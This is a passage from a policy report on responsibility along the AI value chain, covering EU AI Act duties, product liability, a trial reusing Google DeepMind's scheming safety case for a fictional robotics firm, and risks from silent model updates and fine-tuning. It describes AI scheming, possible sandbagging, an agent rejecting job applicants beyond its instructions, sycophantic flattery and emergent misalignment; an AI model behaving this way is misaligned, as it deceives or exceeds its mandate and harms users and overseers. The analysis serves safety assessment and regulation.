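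The written agreement between a high-risk provider and its supplier must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that make tools or components public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they release is a general-purpose model. Naming AI models in the text makes the duty harder for a model provider to dispute, though it may not have extended the duty much, since "components" arguably covered them already. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to bring general-purpose model providers under the duty and make breaches punishable.

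#### How large the fines can be

The European Union put these breaches in the same tier as breaches of the transparency rules. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the maximum fine for transparency breaches as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same as for model providers. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this to slightly larger companies. A model provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and a fine-tuning firm with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

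The fines may not reach every supplier. The new provision refers to "providers and operators", and the Act defines operators to include deployers, importers, distributors and product manufacturers. A company that supplies only a dataset or a web service is not obviously any of these, although it may need a written agreement with the provider.

### Applying the rules to the triage chain

The hospital starts as a deployer, but its own decisions could make it a provider.

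| What happens | Likely provider afterwards |
|---|---|
| The hospital sells or uses the assistant under its own name | The hospital, unless a contract leaves the duties with the builder |
| The hospital disables the block on children's records | The hospital, because the builder assessed the assistant only for adults |
| The hospital retrains the assistant on its own records | The hospital, if the builder did not foresee this and it affects compliance |
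| The builder installs a new version of the fine-tuned model | The builder, which needs a new conformity assessment if the change is substantial |
| The hospital tells nurses to rank patients with a general-purpose chatbot | The hospital |

A hospital that disabled the block on children's records would take on all the builder's duties for its version, and few hospitals could carry them out alone. The builder would have to supply its documentation, describe known failures and give the hospital access for testing. It presumably could not avoid this by ruling out high-risk use, as the maker of the chatbot in the last row could, because it sold the assistant for a high-risk use.

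The Act doesn't seem to require the hospital to tell the builder what it has done. CERRE points out that a third party that modifies a system has no direct duty to notify the original provider, so the original provider may not know that it has to help. The hospital has good reason to ask for help, but only if it realises that it has become the provider.

The fine-tuning firm and the model provider remain suppliers, and they must agree with the builder in writing on what they will give it. In an earlier example, the fine-tuning firm gave the builder only an overall error rate, not the much higher rate for patients aged 80 or over. The Act requires instructions for use to give a system's performance for specific groups where appropriate, so the builder could argue that it needs the results for each age group to comply. The builder should still name those results in the contract, because the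 new list of documentation, failure modes and access applies to former providers, not to suppliers.

The deployer's duty on input data may also cover part of an interface hazard. If the hospital's record system cuts off long notes before the assistant reads them, the hospital is arguably supplying data that does not suit the assistant's purpose. But the hospital cannot act on that duty until someone notices the missing text, and the Act does not specifically require either software company to test the two products together.

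Different regulators will supervise different parts of this chain. The AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, but not medical devices or other Annex I products. If the triage assistant is a medical device, a national authority would examine the assistant while the AI Office remained responsible for the model.

### When nobody decides to change the purpose

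The third route to becoming a provider works well when a company deliberately chooses a high-risk purpose for a system. In one CERRE example, a company connects a general-purpose AI system to a tool that reads CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. That purpose is high-risk, so the company becomes the provider even though it has not altered the system technically.

#### Recruitment staff with a general assistant

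Suppose the company instead licenses a general assistant for all its employees. Recruitment staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. It is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system.

Under a low threshold, many ordinary employers would become providers because of what a few employees typed. CERRE warns that this could undermine the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. But if the threshold is high, a company could use the assistant to choose its shortlist and avoid the rules by having a person copy out the result.

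The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that summarises CVs might qualify, but one that compares candidates is more doubtful, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. Osborne Clarke advises in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

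The sensible dividing line is probably whether the assistant's output regularly affects who advances, and whether the employer knows or should know this. An employer could comply by banning comparisons, or by accepting the provider's duties and testing the assistant properly. The second option may be impossible in practice, because a maker that has ruled out high-risk use in its terms does not have to give the employer its documentation or describe known failures. The employer also has no earlier conformity assessment to build on.

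#### An agent that takes on the task itself

In another example, the maker of the general assistant enables it to plan and use other software. A company connects the resulting agent to its internal systems, and the agent begins doing things that contribute to a high-risk purpose. For instance, a manager might ask it to clear a backlog of emails, and it might start rejecting job applicants even though nobody chose to use it for recruitment.

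Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, advertising and documentation. An agent cannot change this purpose by its own actions, and it cannot be the third party that takes over the duties. CERRE concludes that the rule on changes of purpose is poorly suited to agents and leaves open whether the agent's maker or the company using it should be responsible.

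According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. That makes it easier to classify the agent as high-risk, but it doesn't settle who its provider is. The company that connected the agent to the applicants' files could most easily have prevented the rejections, by limiting the agent's access. However, the maker is better able to predict how loosely the agent will interpret an instruction. A workable rule would need to require the maker to disclose that tendency and the company to control what the agent can access.

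### Suppliers that have no contract with the provider

The rule on written agreements assumes that the provider of the high-risk system knows its suppliers. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, doubts that this is realistic. The provider may buy a general-purpose system from one company and have no contract with the company that trained the model inside it, or not even know who that company is. An agent may consult a search engine while running, and the search company may not know that a high-risk system is using its results. The search service may be free to use, but it is not open-source, so the exemption does not clearly apply.

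Schnurr compares two ways for the information to reach the high-risk provider. Each supplier could report to the provider directly, as the wording of the Act suggests, or each company could collect what it needs from its own suppliers and pass it down the chain. He prefers the second and would limit the legal duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless their marketing or other circumstances showed that they had accepted it.

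Passing information down the chain is practical, and railway suppliers already hand over their application conditions this way. However, Article 25 does not regulate agreements further up the chain. In the triage chain, the builder could demand evidence from the fine-tuning firm, but the fine-tuning firm would have to negotiate with the model provider for anything beyond the basic information that Article 53 guarantees.

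Limiting the duty to direct contracts would also suit large technology companies, including some that supported the work. A model supplier could sell through an intermediary and owe the builder nothing under this rule. But the concern about cost is reasonable, since a supplier with thousands of customers could otherwise face constant requests. Schnurr proposes that each request be tied to a specific legal duty, and that the builder be able to ask for more when the supplier's part has more influence on the system's risks. Under that test, the company that trained the triage model would have to disclose a good deal.

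Schnurr also suggests an arrangement similar to a master file. A supplier could show its most sensitive evidence to a regulator or a trusted third party, which would check it for the provider. He acknowledges that the Act does not currently provide a separate legal basis for this.

The Omnibus did not settle whether a supplier can opt out of sharing information by ruling out high-risk use. A former provider that has ruled out such use need not help a new provider, but the rule on written agreements contains no such exception. A company whose terms forbid high-risk use may therefore still owe information if a customer builds its product into a high-risk system. CERRE raised this problem before the Omnibus became law.

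### Older systems and unfinished guidance

Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the European Union's new recitals, the exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model. A builder that sells its first triage assistant in 2027, before the rules start, could keep selling the same design to private hospitals for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

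The exemption avoids forcing companies to reassess old products all at once, but it may discourage improvements. A builder that knows its assistant underrates elderly patients might put off retraining it, because a significant change would bring the whole product under the Act.

The Commission has been slow to explain the rules. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. Separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification were still in preparation, according to a Commission document on IPEX, a website for EU parliamentary documents, and CERRE described them as forthcoming in June. The Omnibus requires the Commission's guidelines to cover deployers' duties as well as Article 25. The AI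 Office may also publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers and suppliers, which would help small builders that cannot negotiate their own.

### Who pays when a component or a modification is defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and lets an injured person claim compensation without proving negligence, though they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court can presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that harm, so a breach of the AI Act could help a patient's claim.

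The manufacturer of the finished product is liable. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer integrated the component or authorised its integration, and the component made the product defective. An injured patient could therefore sue the triage builder, the fine-tuning firm or the model provider, and where several of them are liable for the same harm, each can owe the full amount. The model provider can be liable without a contract with the builder, so it could owe damages to a patient even if, on Schnurr's reading of the AI Act, it had no duty to give the builder information.

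A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the manufacturer's instructions. For example, if the builder asked for a model that ignored all notes after the first page, the fine-tuning firm could blame that specification.

A party that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. This defence works much better for an aircraft or a machine, whose parts are usually distinct, than for a fine-tuned model.

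The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. A patient whose heart attack went untreated could claim under it, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by an agent usually could not.

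## Reusing Google DeepMind's safety case in another company: the RobotCorp trial

The EU AI Act requires some model suppliers to share information with the companies that build on their models. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues published a role-play that comes close to testing whether those companies could build a safety case on what they receive. The team took a safety case that Google DeepMind had written about its own use of a model and tried to use it as a component safety case for an invented customer called RobotCorp. Very little of it transferred, and the team had to write most of RobotCorp's argument itself.

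### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

Google DeepMind published its case in May 2025. The case deals with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a review that Stephen Barrett also led, breaks the argument into two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, which means some knowledge of what it is, where it is running and how people oversee it.
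2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in question, lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests of them.

If both steps are right, the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims. The first step relies on a comparison with employees. Google DeepMind argued that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar supervision would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed.

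Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They found it more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, and commended Google DeepMind for publishing its tests. But they thought the comparison with employees was closer to intuition than evidence. Faulty software has caused disasters without any stealth, by getting past ordinary checks and into important systems. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

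The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures were both accidents, so they do not prove that a saboteur would have escaped notice. Still, a deliberate fault that looks like an honest mistake could do as much damage. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the level the reviewers counted as severe.

The reviewers also thought the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had tested only the model, whereas a working agent also has tools, stored memory and information about its surroundings, any of which could make it more capable. Google DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

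### An invented robotics company

RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software faster and more cheaply. The team pretended that Gemini 2.5 was Google DeepMind's newest model because the published safety case covered it.

The company will not accept a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty from the agent's code. It counts harm over the robots' whole lifetime, including injuries from faults the agent wrote years earlier.

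Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on the scenario for 12 weeks, with support from two others. Some played the experts who write a safety case, and others played the manager who must act on it. Their main aim was to try out a method for checking that decision-makers understand the safety case they have, and they chose the attempt to reuse Google DeepMind's case as the scenario.

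### Why the case did not transfer

Google DeepMind made its claim about use inside Google, where it could assume that supervision existed and worked. Barrett and colleagues note that a customer gets the model but not the oversight around it, so RobotCorp would lack that supervision.

Google's supervision was in effect a condition of use, but it was not defined clearly enough for RobotCorp to reproduce. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work, who could stop it or how quickly. The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

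The two companies were also concerned with different scales of harm. Google DeepMind's case was about "severe harm" but gave no figure, so the reviewers supplied their own thresholds: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The financial threshold is 100 times RobotCorp's limit. A $50 million accident caused by the agent's code would be five times RobotCorp's limit, but Google DeepMind's claim could still be true.

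The mismatch doesn't depend on which figure the reviewers chose, although the factor of 100 does. In another paper, Google DeepMind wrote that a self-driving car crash would not count as severe harm. A factory robot killing one worker presumably wouldn't count either, but RobotCorp's limit allows no deaths.

Finally, some objections to the safety case were unresolved. Google DeepMind had identified some of them and maintained that the case would hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. A customer that relied on the case would be accepting risks that nobody had measured, much as the Nimrod project team did when it signed off a safety case with open hazards.

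Google DeepMind never offered its safety case to customers, so unsurprisingly a customer could not use it. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. The trial is more useful for identifying what a component safety case would need to contain.

### Which arguments can travel with a model

Researchers divide safety arguments about AI models into three types, and a customer could reuse some more easily than others.

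| Type of argument | What it claims | Whether a customer could reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm, even without supervision | Yes, unless the customer's tools or data make the model more capable |
| Control | Safeguards around the model would prevent the harm | Only if the customer has equivalent safeguards |
| Alignment | The model would not try to cause the harm | Yes, if this holds in the customer's setting too |

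Barrett and colleagues conclude that what Google DeepMind presented as an inability argument was really a control argument, because it assumed supervision. They doubt that true inability arguments will work for the most capable models, though such an argument would be very useful to companies like RobotCorp. They cite a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that models now show both stealth and situational awareness. An alignment argument would also be useful, but they know of none that claims a model is safe in every setting.

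Only control arguments remain, and each customer has to make its own. Barrett and colleagues consider this a major structural problem for a technology that millions of organisations use.

Even a true inability argument would cover a provider's model only when the model was used with stated kinds of tools and access. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that prompts, tools, retrieved documents and working practices shape a model's behaviour, so nobody can assess its safety apart from the system around it. If RobotCorp gave its agent a long-term memory that the provider had not tested, RobotCorp would have to test the agent again.

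*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises proposals for separate safety cases for stages of a model's development, such as its initial training, on the grounds that a safety case should evaluate the whole system. However, it accepts that safety cases often include analyses of individual components. A component safety case fits this view if the customer uses it as one part of a case for the finished product.

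### What the team did instead

The team first restricted the agent to the people who develop the robots' software, though the original plan was to make it available throughout RobotCorp. The team excluded RobotCorp's safety and cybersecurity staff because the agent might otherwise help build the systems meant to catch its own faults.

The team also widened the safety case to cover RobotCorp's software development process, the way the company learns from problems, and the robots themselves, as well as the agent. This allowed the argument to rely on checks of the agent's code before it entered a product, and on physical protections in the robots that would work even if the code was bad.

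The team also dropped the assumption that supervision works as well on an AI agent as on an employee, because no measurement could confirm or refute it. They replaced it with the claim that RobotCorp's checks would catch a stated share of harmful changes made by a highly skilled adversary. RobotCorp can test this by planting such changes and counting how many its checks catch.

Finally, the team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether RobotCorp's head of product development should pay for developing the new safeguards and gathering evidence that they worked. The team had no such evidence yet, so it could not justify deployment. The company could reverse the funding decision cheaply, and deployment would need separate approval later.

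#### A claim that lasts three months

The new safety case claims that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The team divided this allowance among the possible causes:

| Cause of harm | Share of the allowance |
|---|---|
| People using the agent maliciously | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |

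The shares add up to 1 in 10,000. The team argued only the scheming share in detail and left the other two causes to separate safety cases that it did not write. It also did not derive the overall figure. If RobotCorp renewed the claim every three months at the same level, the allowance would be about 1 in 2,500 a year.

The draft also has a gap in its arithmetic. It assigns the full 1 in 40,000 allowance for scheming to harm done through the robots' software, but that allowance also has to cover harm from an agent acting directly on RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finances. If that second route also had a 1 in 40,000 chance, the total for all causes would be 1 in 8,000, which is over the limit. The team noted that it had not yet divided the allowance between the two routes.

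The claim applies to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent is still allowed to propose code, but not to add code to a product until RobotCorp has repeated its tests. RobotCorp therefore has a clear duty to respond to changes, provided it learns of them.

Suspending the agent would not remove its code from robots that RobotCorp had already sold. The team proposed that if RobotCorp confirmed scheming, it should audit every product containing that code and recall robots if necessary. The team accepted that some risk would remain.

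### How much the trial shows

RobotCorp is fictional, and nobody deployed an agent or built the new safeguards. Most of the evidence in the safety case is marked "to be gathered". The team listed 18 objections to its own draft and treated only one as settled. It also did not compare the cost of the safeguards with the expected productivity gain, a comparison a real manager would need before investing.

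The authors have reasons to favour this approach. Robin Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, the safety-case method used in both the review and the trial, and Barrett led the review that supplied many of the trial's objections. The two papers should therefore count as one line of criticism rather than as independent confirmation of each other.

These weaknesses affect RobotCorp's replacement safety case more than the main finding, because Google DeepMind's claim clearly covered internal use and a much larger scale of harm. It is still unknown whether a real company could do better with its own safeguards. The trial suggests that the work would be hard, because a small team with expert help could not finish even the argument about scheming in 12 weeks.

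The draft still included Google DeepMind's inability argument as one of three lines of defence, although the team considered the argument flawed and expects to remove it from any later version. Removing it would leave RobotCorp with almost nothing from the case it had tried to reuse.

### What a provider could supply

Barrett and colleagues recommend that providers supply three kinds of information with a model:

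- **Conditions of use.** The provider would list these with its safety claims, as railway suppliers do with their application conditions. The car industry's ISO 26262 standard has a similar arrangement for parts that a supplier develops without knowing which car they will go into.
- **Failure modes.** The provider would describe how the model fails, how someone might attack it and how it might scheme, with information on how reliable it is. The customer could then start from a list of dangers and judge which ones matter for its product.
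- **Capability results for a named version.** RobotCorp has to know how skilled an adversary its checks must withstand. The provider could publish test results that help to answer this, and specify the exact configuration they apply to, so that customers know when the results are out of date.

The list of failure modes would probably have helped RobotCorp most. When the team compared its draft with British government guidance on malicious insiders, it found dangers it had not considered, such as that the agent might manipulate employees or help an outsider get into the company's systems. A provider that had studied its model's behaviour across many uses could have warned RobotCorp of such dangers at the start.

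*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* has a longer list of what developers should give outside reviewers, and much of it would be just as useful to customers. The list includes the weakest parts of the argument, the evidence that would overturn it and the changes that would make it invalid. Developers could show confidential evidence to trusted reviewers under controlled access, as long as they disclosed that the evidence exists and how the argument uses it. The review took about four person-months. Few small customers could spare that much staff time, so they would need to share a review, as they do with auditors' reports.

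### What developers give customers now

According to Barrett and colleagues, frontier developers did not offer component safety cases to their customers as of August 2026. This had probably not changed by December. OpenAI has published more about safety cases since August, but mainly about its own decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and gives guidelines for the company's own training runs. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage.

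OpenAI's *frontier governance framework* explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks under California law and systemic risks under the EU AI Act. A customer could learn from it how OpenAI manages large-scale risks, but not whether a particular robot would be safe running code that OpenAI's model wrote.

Customers can also read the system card or model card that developers usually publish with a new model, and the usage policy they must follow. These cover part of what RobotCorp would need:

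| What RobotCorp needs | Closest document | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Usage policy | Which safety claims depend on each rule |
| Failure modes | Limitations listed in the card | How likely each failure is in RobotCorp's kind of work |
| Capability results for a named version | Test results in the card | Whether they still apply with RobotCorp's tools and permissions |

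The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the scheming case and reports that an experimental version from March 2025 stayed below Google DeepMind's alert threshold, which is set below the level of capability considered dangerous. Google DeepMind therefore assumes that models developed before its next regular round of tests will not reach the dangerous level. This may be a reasonable way to schedule tests, but RobotCorp needs to know whether the version it is about to install could get a dangerous fault past its engineers.

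A usage policy could leave the same gap as vague instructions for the triage assistant. It might require human supervision of the model without specifying how many faults the supervisors must catch. To find out that number, RobotCorp would have to run its own tests or persuade the provider to share more of its results.

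## When one party's change breaks another's argument: model updates and fine-tuning

RobotCorp planned to repeat its tests after any change to its coding agent, but often another firm makes the change. A model provider may replace a model or alter the servers that run it, and a fine-tuning firm may accidentally weaken a safeguard.

### How much a test result covers

Suppose the builder of the triage assistant runs 3,000 tests of whether it ignores a mention of chest pain, and it never does. The true failure rate may still be above zero. But if it were 0.1%, the chance of passing all 3,000 tests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The builder can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this limit.

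The claim holds only for the conditions the builder tested. If 30 of the 3,000 notes were dictated rather than typed, the limit for dictated notes is about 3 ÷ 30, or 10%. A hospital that switched its nurses to dictation could no longer rely on most of the evidence, even though the model had not changed.

The claim also holds only for the version tested. The builder may have good reasons to expect a new version to behave like the old one, but the 3,000 results set no statistical limit on the new version's failure rate. A short retest is not enough to restore the claim. If an update raised the failure rate to 0.5%, the new version would still pass all 300 tests in a retest about 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰).

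### Changes from upstream

#### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default version of GPT-4o. The new version flattered people excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

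OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it launched the update despite the testers' doubts. Over the following weekend, it recognised the problem from users' feedback and its own monitoring. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

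OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. VentureBeat (2025) reported that OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April and a fuller one on 2 May. A firm whose staff used ChatGPT for advice might therefore have heard about the change only after OpenAI had begun to reverse it. The firm could not have detected the change from the model's name, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year under the same name.

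#### The faults in Claude's servers

In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude models began giving worse answers although Anthropic had not meant to change them. The cause was three separate faults in the systems that ran the models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's own account, describes them:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic shared work among its servers then made this worse, and the figure peaked at 16% on 31 August.
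- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- **Lost words.** At about the same time, new code exposed a fault that sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word.

Users noticed the decline, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed contradictory. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

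Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of customer notices, shows that the company opened an incident in early September. On 9 September, Anthropic gave customers the dates of two faults, one of which had begun five weeks earlier. It published its technical account on 17 September.

A hospital that tested its triage assistant every day could easily have missed the early stage. If one in ten misrouted requests had produced a visibly worse answer, such answers would have made up 0.08% of the total at first. A daily run of 100 tests would have had about an 8% chance of catching one, rising to about 80% at the peak. Insisting on a fixed version of the model would not have prevented the problem, because the faults were in the servers.

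#### Newer cases and measurements

Anthropic received another run of complaints in spring 2026, this time about its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the models. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times, and told users so in the product. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Wider testing later showed that the instruction lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

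Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. They did not affect customers who connected their own software directly to the models, so a builder needs to know both which model and which of a provider's products it depends on.

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. The share of the programs it wrote that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the fall came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. Even a cosmetic change to a model's output can therefore break a customer's software.

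Researchers have since measured changes across many online model services. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded the probabilities of the possible next words. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year, but none on OpenAI's 19 services. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used a method that needs only the words in the answers and found lasting changes on 8 of 53 services within 23 days. According to a public log, one of these changes occurred because a hosting company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

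These methods can detect a change but cannot show whether it matters to a customer. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights, and the 2026 study covered only cheap services, so the rates may be lower for the leading providers' main models.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran long simulated conversations with users who expressed delusions or conspiracy theories. They tested GPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. OpenAI can point that name at a new version at any time, so customers could expect some change, but they could not tell from the name when it happened. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on ChatGPT's website, so a test through one is weak evidence about behaviour through the other.

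A dated model version is supposed to stay the same, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible exception. The experiment measured how an AI grader influences agents that adapt to its grades. The effect was strong in May 2026 with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the grader, but absent from all eight repeat runs in June. The paper infers that OpenAI silently changed the model, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Chauvin and colleagues had tracked the same version hourly between June and December 2025 and found no change.

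### Four linked hospital systems

In these cases the change made the product itself worse or less predictable. An update can also improve one product and make another less safe. In his paper for CERRE, Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors for its surgical patients:

| System | What it does | What it uses from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery | Nothing from the other three |
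| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give | A's risk rating |
| C | Warns ward staff when a patient deteriorates | A's risk rating, which sets how easily the alarm goes off |
| D | Helps to allocate beds and plan discharges | C's estimate of the chance of deterioration |

The provider of System A retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The provider had described this kind of update in its original assessment, so the update probably does not count as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act. But the vendors of B and C tested their systems with A's old ratings, and the new ratings may fall outside the range they tested.

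Some invented figures show how this could harm patients. Suppose the update reduces the share of patients rated high-risk from 20% to 12%. Of every 10,000 patients, 800 move out of that group, and 80 of those later deteriorate on the ward. System C would have missed four of the 80 (5%) with the sensitive alarm settings for high-risk patients, but it misses 16 (20%) with the looser settings. Twelve more patients therefore deteriorate without a warning, even though System A has become more accurate and nobody has changed System C.

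Schnurr leaves open who should be responsible. System A's provider may not know that System C exists, and System C's vendor may not hear about the update. The hospital connected the systems, so it is the one party that should know about every link. It could list the links and forward each update notice to the vendors concerned. It could also run the old and new versions of System A side by side for a few weeks. The hospital would easily notice the drop from 20% to 12% without knowing how the models work, and System C's vendor could then adjust the alarm before the new version went live.

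### Changes from downstream

A firm that fine-tunes a model can invalidate the provider's safety claims even if its training data is harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests. After training on one such collection, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model.

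Both models are old, and the figures may not apply to current ones. But the finding gives a fine-tuning firm a reason to repeat the provider's safety tests, because a test of medical accuracy would not show that the model had become more willing to answer dangerous requests. Similarly, routine purity tests did not reveal the contaminant in valsartan.

In a later study, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. When they asked the model a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. They use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on one narrow bad behaviour causes bad behaviour in many other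 areas.

The team also trained a model on similar insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. That model did not show the effect, so the insecure code alone was not the cause. The apparent intention behind the answers seems to have mattered. In an extended version of the work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, misaligned answers reached 50% in some cases.

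In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, which is closer to the triage chain. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. Their training data was bad throughout, whereas a careful firm's medical text might contain only a few errors, so these results do not show that ordinary medical fine-tuning is likely to cause the effect. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it, so the problem may be easy to repair if someone notices it.

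Fine-tuning on this scale falls far below the EU's one-third compute threshold. The modifier may also lack the information to find the risks it has created, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*.

### The remedies and what they cost

#### Fixed versions and retirement dates

The builder can ask the provider for a version that stays fixed until the builder chooses to switch. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documents of nine model providers. All nine had versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could use to hold a version fixed, and only two published which version each general name currently pointed to. One general name, deepseek-chat, covered ten documented releases in 19 months.

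None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that they received the model the provider had evaluated for safety. Such a check is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each model version by a code computed from its contents, and customers can use that code to check that they are getting the exact version they tested.

Providers eventually retire old versions, because each one needs computers and staff to run. The retirement date for the same model can depend on the supplier. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A builder that needs four months to test a replacement should have a contract that guarantees both versions will be available for at least that long. It could instead run a model with published weights on its own computers, but would then have to maintain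 the servers and make any security fixes itself.

#### Advance notice

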